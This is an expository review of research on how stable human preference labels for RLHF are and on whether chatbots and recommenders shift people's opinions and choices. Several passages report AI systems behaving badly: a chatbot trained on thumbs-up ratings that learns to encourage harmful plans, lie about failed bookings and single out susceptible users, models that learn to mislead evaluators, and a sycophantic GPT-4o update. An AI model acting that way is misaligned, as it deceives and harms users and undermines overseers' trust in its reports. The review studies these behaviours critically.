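- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants in every situation is to do exactly what she does.
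- She wants the opposite of that, and always picks the worst option by her own lights.

Each takes only a few lines of code once the behaviour is known. A sensible account is probably longer, because it would have to include facts about her biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price she names. Reversing both the planner and the goal in a sensible account produces another that is about as simple, in which she wants the opposite and does everything wrong.

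The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, but the basic point doesn't depend on either. More data won't help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking her what she wants doesn't solve the problem either, because her answers are also behaviour. They are evidence about her wants only if we assume that she mostly knows what she wants and says so.

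People can judge what others want, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. Some researchers build specific biases, such as impatience, into their models and infer them along with the preferences. Others start with a model of a person who is rational apart from random errors, then adjust it to fit the data. Looking at how someone decides could also help. If Alice's calculations used only the cards, she was probably playing for money, but drawing that conclusion requires knowing which part of her brain represents the cards.

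Economists also make such an assumption when they say people "overprice" the long shot, since the bets and the answers alone don't show that the price is the mistake.

### What an annotator's answer stands for

RLHF also depends on an assumption about why a developer should follow an annotator's answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. On the extension model, annotators stand in for the developer and should answer as the developer would. On the evidence model, their answers are evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. On the authority model, they have a right to help decide how the system behaves, as a sort of "mini-legislature" for the public.

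If 75 of 100 annotators call a joke offensive, how a developer should use that result depends on the annotators' role. If they are standing in for the developer's own judgment, the developer can overrule all 100. If they are being asked in order to learn what the community finds offensive, the result is 75%, and recording the joke simply as "offensive" loses information about the disagreement. If they have the authority to decide, their answers are votes, and the developer needs a fair rule for counting them.

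Coyne finds all three models in published work, often with no argument for the choice. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their model to "our preferences", and they favoured hiring annotators who agreed with them. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which fits the evidence model. In jury learning, the developer chooses which groups' judgements count and in what proportion, which treats the groups as having authority.

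Developers can run into problems when they mix incompatible models of the annotators' role. Removing annotators who disagree with company staff makes sense if the annotators are standing in for the staff, but defeats the purpose if they are supposed to represent the public. Vague instructions can cause the same confusion. An annotator told to check that replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't know whether to apply company policy, her own view or her neighbours' view. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

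Coyne proposes splitting the task, using extension for matters of style, evidence for medical dosages and community standards, and authority for political controversies. This seems sensible, although somebody still has to decide how much each part counts when they conflict. Authority is the hardest of the three to justify in practice. Coyne says a lone annotator has no authority, and a group has it only if it is randomly chosen or representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

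How much it matters that annotators form a preference while answering also depends on the model of their role. An annotator who stands in for the developer can make up her answer on the spot, as long as the developer would give the same one. If her answer is meant to show what a community thinks, it may instead reflect how the developer worded the question. And if annotators are voting, wording the question gives the developer some control over the result.

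## How stable are the human judgements used to train language models?

Human judgements are less stable than RLHF assumes, but nobody can say by how much, because developers rarely ask the same annotator about the same reply twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that allow a similar check. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts range from benign to harmful, and many are meant to divide opinion.

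### The same annotator, asked twice

Ghafouri and colleagues found near-duplicate prompts with a program that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where identical lists score 1, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, where the same prompts recur, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They called an annotator inconsistent if her scores for two near-duplicates differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Scores differed by that much in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

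Some of the differences are hard to defend. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the same correct explanation of a geocaching rule scores of 89 and 15.

But both totals include differences that may be reasonable. The prompts were identical in all 136 PRISM cases, but the replies were identical in only 65, so in the other 71 the annotator was scoring something at least slightly different. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was worse than the other in four of them. One pair, for example, consists of a question about how a school records grades and a question about what personal details it holds on its pupils. Annotators scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected, in 106 comparisons, but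 these are counted among the 240 "inconsistencies" and make up nearly half of them.

The three remaining pairs make a better test because each contains the same request in different words, though a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. On these pairs, 17% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Both requests are dangerous, but someone reading quickly might mistake "maximize power" for an ordinary engineering job.

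The PRISM rate is also uncertain because Ghafouri and colleagues report two different figures. In an appendix, they apply the same 0.9 threshold but count 43,933 pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. They don't explain how this fits with the 20% of 683 pairs.

They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the annotator, prompt, reply and model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where the annotator had no view to report, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the annotator scored that reply 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. The last looked like a real but unsettled view.

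These cases show that some people give very different scores to identical text. They can't show how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 were selected for a difference of at least 15 points. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues generally called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and pleasantries ended up in that category. The score a chatbot learns for "Hi there!" also doesn't matter much. The 14 constructed preferences are more worrying, because they concern the kind of reply that developers most want guidance on.

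### Leaving out the inconsistent annotators

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. It rests on a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't use repeated or reworded prompts at all. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

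inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance of her scores in random sets of prompts

A ratio near 1 means that her scores within a theme are as scattered as her scores on unrelated prompts.

But prompts on the same theme may deserve different scores. Suppose Rosa scores three prompts about children 85, 90 and 95 because the whole subject alarms her, while Tom reads each one closely and scores them 10, 50 and 95. If their other scores are equally varied, Rosa counts as more consistent, though Tom may be the better judge.

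This could also explain a pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize, which is that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They interpret this as a sign that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness, and they may be right. But people who score everything on a sensitive theme as harmful will have high averages and little variation, however stable their judgements are.

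The 18.6% figure is doubtful. To calculate it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took their majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators, rather than from all of them, flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% seems to add the effects of two opposite filters. Some verdicts would presumably flip with any random half of the annotators, since so many of the prompts divide opinion, but the paper doesn't report how many. The paper also reports that filtering shifts the average score by 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves, and dropping one of them would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

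Nobody has yet compared reward models trained with and without the inconsistent annotators, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering them out would help. If many of them judge like Tom, removing them could make the model worse. They would also be hard to screen out in advance, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio.

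### Choices that people don't recognize

Wu tested for choice blindness in the annotation task. Each of his 50 participants compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one in each pair. After four of the choices, the next page swapped in the rejected reply as if the participant had chosen it and asked why it was better. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant chose a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other reply, which said Lucifer *was* a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

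This doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. Participants could see both replies when they chose, and the swap came afterwards, when they could see only one. Those who missed the swap may still have had good reasons for their original choice. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the reasons participants gave fitted the reply they had chosen, and in 21% they fitted the substitute. Most of the rest were too vague to match with either.

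The pairs in this experiment came from a public dataset that already had a preferred reply for each pair. Wu's participants agreed with those labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But two people can disagree while each holds a stable preference. Someone would have to give the same people the same pairs again to find out whether the labels are stable, which Wu leaves to future work.

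Some developers use language models instead of people as judges, so Wu also tested fifteen models. Each model picked a reply and gave its reasons, then received a message matter-of-factly attributing the opposite choice to it. Nine models accepted the error in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Each model's reasons were still in the conversation, so it could detect the error just by matching text. When the models had stated only their choice, without reasons, four accepted the error significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six of the models still detected nearly every error.

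Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better, the median model switched in 91% of trials. This is a different weakness from choice blindness, because the models had correctly rejected false reports of the same choices. The fifteen models include GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are far behind today's best. A developer who only wants a label can also avoid the problem by recording the first answer. But Wu's results give no reason to think that replacing people with models makes the judgements stable.

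### Errors that shrink a preference and errors that reverse it

How much unstable labels matter depends on whether the errors have a direction. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, and that one label in five then flips at random. A keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of B's, so its share becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A still wins, by less. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05. More generally, if p is A's true share and a fraction e of all labels flip at random, A's new share p′ satisfies

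p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the share of labels favouring reply A stays on the same side of 50%. With enough labels, the reward model will therefore rank the two replies correctly, though it will need more labels than if none had flipped.

Now suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A, a plain answer, to B, a confident one. The developer asks which reply is more "impressive", and this wording leads a quarter of A's supporters to pick B, while none of B's supporters switch. A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and B wins. Only 15% of the labels have changed, fewer than in the first example, but all in B's favour. If the same number had flipped at random, A would still have won with 57%. As with the travel site's questions to Nadia, more answers would only make the developer more certain of the wrong ranking.

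A consistent error can't reverse every preference so easily. To overturn the original 90% majority, the wording would have to make more than 44% of A's supporters change their answer. A reversal is most likely where opinion is already close, as it often is on political or moral questions.

The PluriHarms pairs include an example of each kind of error. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. The averages for the two reactor requests were 80 and 65, so if those requests are equivalent, the wording moved the group's judgement by 15 points.

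Wu's last experiment concerns the random kind. He trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some of them. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the two replies' scores in a small model, and swapping 33% halved it in a larger one. But accuracy, or how often the model scores the preferred reply higher, hardly changed. In the small model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

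Wu takes this as a warning that the usual test can miss serious damage, which is partly right. With 30% of the labels swapped, the small model ranked about a fifth of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps did much more harm than swapping those with the widest. At 50% random swaps, the labels carry no information, and choosing the highest-scoring of 64 replies was no better than choosing one at random, although replies appeared to improve steadily when judged by the reward model's own scores. But the formula for random errors also predicts a smaller gap with nearly the same accuracy.

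Wu made the swaps himself, at rates he chose. The experiment therefore shows how bad labels would affect a reward model, but it doesn't measure how many bad labels real datasets contain. Even combined with the experiment on people, it doesn't show that 91% of labels are corrupt, or even 16%.

### Tired or distressed annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that a consistent error could come from the annotators' working conditions rather than the wording. People who spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm, on low pay and with little support, might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together.

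Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of picking the comforting reply by δ. The overall share for that reply then rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model scores the comforting reply 0.12 higher than the other. Averaging the labels does not remove the shift, even if the annotators never influence one another.

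Training can then magnify this small lead. Developers usually penalize a language model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, a lead of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured reply over its rival by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the comforting reply's odds by 3.3. Training magnifies real preferences in the same way.

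Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200 and their labels have a correlation of just 0.1 within each team, they provide about as much information as labels from 48 independent people. The correlation doesn't change the size of the bias, but it makes the bias harder to measure.

All these numbers are illustrations. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say plainly that they have no direct evidence of such a shift among the people who compare replies for RLHF. They propose five tests:

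- Annotators' preference for validating replies should grow with their exposure to distressing material.
- Trained models should show the pattern mostly on prompts about distress or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral ones.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions should differ most on those same prompts.
- Affected models should spend more of a reply on validation before they suggest doing anything.
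- When a prompt could call for either a safety refusal or emotional support, affected models should lean towards support.

The first test is by far the most direct, but it needs records that only the developers and their contractors have. The other four examine finished models, and some of their results could also arise because a company chose to make its chatbot warm. For now this is a reasonable hypothesis, and developers could check it with little extra work, using data they may already hold.

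### Changing the question to suit the algorithm

When people's choices don't match the model of their preferences, most researchers try to improve the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people choose. They taught people a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for most moves, gains one for collecting a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People then watched pairs of short paths and picked one path from each pair. A learning algorithm used their picks to infer the points system, which it wasn't given.

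To do that, the algorithm has to assume something about how people compare paths. The usual assumption, called partial return, is that they add up the points earned on each path. Another, called regret, is that they consider how far each path falls short of the best possible play. If the vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the destination on one path and heads straight for the destination on the other, partial return favours the first path and regret favours the second. A third assumption, called change in expected return, is that people add the points earned to how promising the vehicle's final position is. It differs from regret only when the game involves chance.

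Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments, each with two target assumptions and a control group. They tested whether people's choices moved towards the target assumption, and whether the algorithm then learned a points system that led to better play.

| What they changed | Target | Did picks move towards it? | Did the algorithm learn better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's total on screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
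| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to work out the total | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game, tested them in another | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reworded the question in a game with chance | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
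| | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In the game with chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move people towards change in expected return. It moved them significantly towards regret instead, so even people who design questions can't always predict the effect of a new wording.

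The samples were small, with about 40 people per group in the first experiment and nine or ten in the others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also discarded data from 19 of the 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first rewording experiment, because those participants had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention.

Whether this corrects a measurement or manufactures agreement depends on having something to check the answers against. In the game, the researchers had given people the points system, so they could check whether a new question helped the algorithm recover it, and it usually did. They describe their aim as changing how people express what they want without changing what they want. That description is fair when what people want is a set of rules they learned a few minutes earlier.

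Nobody has the true scores for chatbot replies. If a developer trains annotators to weigh accuracy above tone, their labels will agree better with one another and with her model. This will look like progress even if the annotators would have cared about tone without the training. The experiments show that such agreement is a poor guide to how well an algorithm learns the true scores. When people learned to add up points, their picks fitted the algorithm's assumption much better, but the algorithm learned less about the points system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical weakness of partial return, which can leave several points systems equally consistent with the same picks. In the experiment with two games, training people in regret made their picks fit the assumption no better, yet the algorithm learned more.

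The more precise question "Which reply is more accurate?" is often better than "Which reply do you prefer?" But it produces judgements of accuracy, which a developer shouldn't present as what people want.

### Whether a better noise model is enough

A statistician might say that all of this calls only for a better model of errors. Developers can already estimate how reliable each annotator is and how difficult each comparison is, and weight the labels accordingly. An annotator who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would then have little influence on the result.

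Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers would still have to treat different failures differently, because a label that depends on the wording carries some information about values, unlike a label from somebody with no opinion. They add that the inconsistency they found leans towards permissive verdicts, which a standard noise model can't handle. The second point is weaker than it looks because it relies on the measure that would penalize Tom for reading closely.

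A stronger reply is that even the best noise model can't detect errors that don't show up in the data. The statistician's model could detect an effect of wording only if some annotators saw a different wording, and could estimate how much one person's answers vary only if that person answered the same question twice.

Repeating questions is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that having annotators rate 5% of the items a second time would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Writing equivalent versions of a question takes more skill, and if the versions produce different rankings, the developer still has to decide which one measures what she intended to measure.

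## Do recommenders and chatbots change what people want?

Chatbots can change people's opinions and choices, sometimes by a lot, though most of the change in opinion seems to fade within months. Social media feeds usually have smaller effects. It is harder to tell whether any system in public use has learned to change what people want because doing so raised its score in training. Showing this would take evidence about how the system was trained as well as about the people using it.

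### What a chatbot learns from thumbs-up ratings

In theory, rewarding a system for people's approval could teach it to influence them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to do this. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, as the chatbot. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations as the researchers' prompts directed. The researchers trained the chatbot to write more like the conversations that earned a thumbs up and less like those that earned a thumbs down. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

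The chatbot had already been through safety training and behaved well at the start in almost every case. Within a few rounds it was behaving badly in all four settings:

- Therapy: the user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes to hear encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it.
- Booking: the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
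- Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
- Politics: the user asks a question that reveals a political opinion. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Only the advice setting comes close to changing what someone wants. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot gained by going along with a wish or opinion the user already had, and in the booking setting it misled the user about a fact. In the advice setting, it pushed undecided users towards a harmful action. This raised its ratings because Williams and colleagues had arranged for users who took that action to enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, an arrangement the researchers call unrealistic.

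They also doubted that everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement, so in a further test only the susceptible simulated users rewarded it. The chatbot could recognize these users because their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The results also held when the backgrounds didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

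Singling people out pays because it costs nothing with the other users. Suppose that sensible advice earns an average rating of 0.8 from most users and 0.4 from the susceptible ones, while encouragement earns 0.1 and 0.9. Giving everyone sensible advice earns 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.792 on average, and encouraging everyone earns 0.116. Encouraging only the susceptible users earns

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

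The gain is only 0.01, so a developer who watched the average would hardly notice that anything had changed.

Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training data. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to stop the harmful encouragement, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard tests. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead talked people out of travelling, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often changed little after the harmful training, and didn't change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

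The experiment shows what training does with exploitable ratings, but not how many real people give such ratings, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority would be enough. That is a fair reply, but developers usually combine ratings with other rewards, which might outweigh a gain as small as the one above.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence from real evaluators. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and write programs. After RLHF, the models were not much better at either task, but people checking their work under time pressure accepted wrong answers considerably more often. The models had become better at appearing correct, which affects what people believe about an answer rather than what they want from it.

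### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

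OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. If users' ratings helped cause the problem, a trial based on whether users liked the new version was unlikely to reveal it.

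This is the best evidence from a deployed product that rewarding approval can make a model tell people what they like to hear. But it is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company published no test of the thumbs-up reward by itself, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. OpenAI also didn't report measuring what users wanted before and after the update. Most people already enjoy agreement, so the update could have earned its good ratings without changing what anyone wanted.

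Sycophancy extends beyond that update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Forum voters may be harsher than most people, and because the study used only posts they had condemned, the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. Ordinary requests for advice allow a fairer comparison. Human advisers endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time, and the models did so much more often.

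Developers can reduce sycophancy. In its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users than with GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users. These figures are preliminary and come from the company's own measurements of real use. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now well behind the newest ones.

Some companies reward chatbots for engagement rather than approval. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues had a companion app send the replies that a second model predicted would keep people talking. In trials on new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. This doesn't show that the app changed what people wanted, because they may have just enjoyed the better replies.

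For recommenders, the evidence that a system learns to influence people comes mostly from simulations. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes one by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which a simple learning program learned to polarize its simulated users to get more clicks. It could do this because the simulation was built on the assumption that seeing opposing views makes people more extreme. In his own simulation, Sparr explicitly rewarded the program for shifting users' beliefs. He says he isn't trying to prove that this happens in practice, or that the recommenders of the time could have done it.

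### How far a conversation can move someone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of whether chatbots can change real people's attitudes. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Some discussed the proposal with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to persuade them with information, and others discussed it with a human persuader. A control group talked with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics.

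The chatbots moved people's attitudes by about 14 points compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, who were paid to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, moved them by 8.3 points. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, and ordinary recruits by 4.7. Of the people who initially opposed the position the chatbot argued for, 48% ended up supporting it.

The chatbots' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Because the chatbots seem to persuade by supplying information, it is difficult to say whether they changed people's wants or only their beliefs.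 Someone who turns against a policy because she now believes it will raise rents may still want affordable housing, as she did before.

In another of their experiments, people chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to a chatbot raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

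Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026. Among people who answered, the chatbots' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When donors decided again, about four and a half months after their first decision, neither chatbots nor canvassers had a detectable effect. The remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, but some of the 11 points that disappeared could well have been politeness, or could reflect arguments that people later forgot.

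Other studies, over shorter periods, found more lasting effects. Thomas Costello and colleagues, in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), found that a short conversation reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. Perhaps a false belief is easier to change permanently than an opinion about policy, because people keep hearing arguments about policy. The effect also depends on the subject. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment before the 2024 US election in which about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

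In nearly all of this research, the chatbots were told to persuade people. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), went further and optimized chatbots for persuasion. In one version, a second model predicted how far each possible reply would shift the person's attitude, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest prediction. Across nearly 77,000 people, extra training of this general kind made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* notes that the most information-dense chatbots also made the most inaccurate claims. So a system can get better at changing people's attitudes if its score depends on doing so. The researchers chose that goal openly, whereas the worry about ordinary products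 is that a system might learn to influence people while pursuing some other goal.

### Influence that people don't notice

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They were about twice as likely as people without an assistant to write sentences supporting that side, and in a survey straight afterwards their opinions had also moved towards it.

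Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. Suggestions shown while people were writing influenced them more than similar text they only read, and most people didn't notice the bias. This fits the Swedish studies of choice blindness, in which people moved furthest towards a false answer when they had to give reasons for it, though a writing assistant can get people to argue for a view without deceiving them about what they chose.

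In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to steer the person towards something that would benefit a company, such as investing more. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100, but that figure overstates the influence because it counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no secret instructions. Harmful instructions roughly doubled the odds of someone moving towards the harmful belief, which is a better measure. Shen and colleagues also scored the conversations with several existing methods for detecting manipulation, and found that the scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved.

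*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measured only movement towards the manipulative chatbot's aim. People moved 15.3 points, but only 3.3 if they saw its tactics pointed out on screen as they talked. Neither study followed people beyond the session.

A chatbot may influence people's opinions without being designed to. According to Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events can influence readers' social and political opinions. Dolan (2026) calls these shifts subtle in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*. Chatbots can also affect people's choices. For *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to set the US defence budget. Those who talked to a chatbot that framed the issue around particular values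 made different changes from those who talked to a neutral one.

### Choosing a book and judging a quarrel

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot that merely showed sponsored books first, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, 61.2% picked a sponsored book, and fewer than a quarter of them reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told people about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored", the figure was still 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

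The sponsored books were no better than the others, and nearly two in five people chose a different kind of book than they would have with the search page. To see whether participants wanted their book, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the search page and the persuasive chatbots. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among people a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by about one point among those who had used the search page.

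Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that most people stood by their choices. Most did, but if about 35% kept the book at first, a five-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds after learning how they had come to choose it. Many of these readers probably had no opinion of the book before the chatbot described it, so the chatbot helped them form a want as they chose rather than overturning one they already had.

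Cheng and colleagues had 800 people recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it with either a sycophantic chatbot, which took their side, or one more willing to disagree. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the other chatbot making people feel more at fault. It also measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they apologized.

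The same people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. This is the best evidence that real users would reward the kind of behaviour Williams and colleagues built into their simulation. Training on such ratings will favour a chatbot that leaves people less willing to make up with each other, though nobody involved wants that.

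### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments on recommenders have mostly found smaller effects. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some of the more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users they studied a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the sites and saw different posts, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also for three months, and found no change in any of their eight measures of political attitudes.

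An experiment with video recommendations had a similar result. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on their policy opinions, although the exposure was short.

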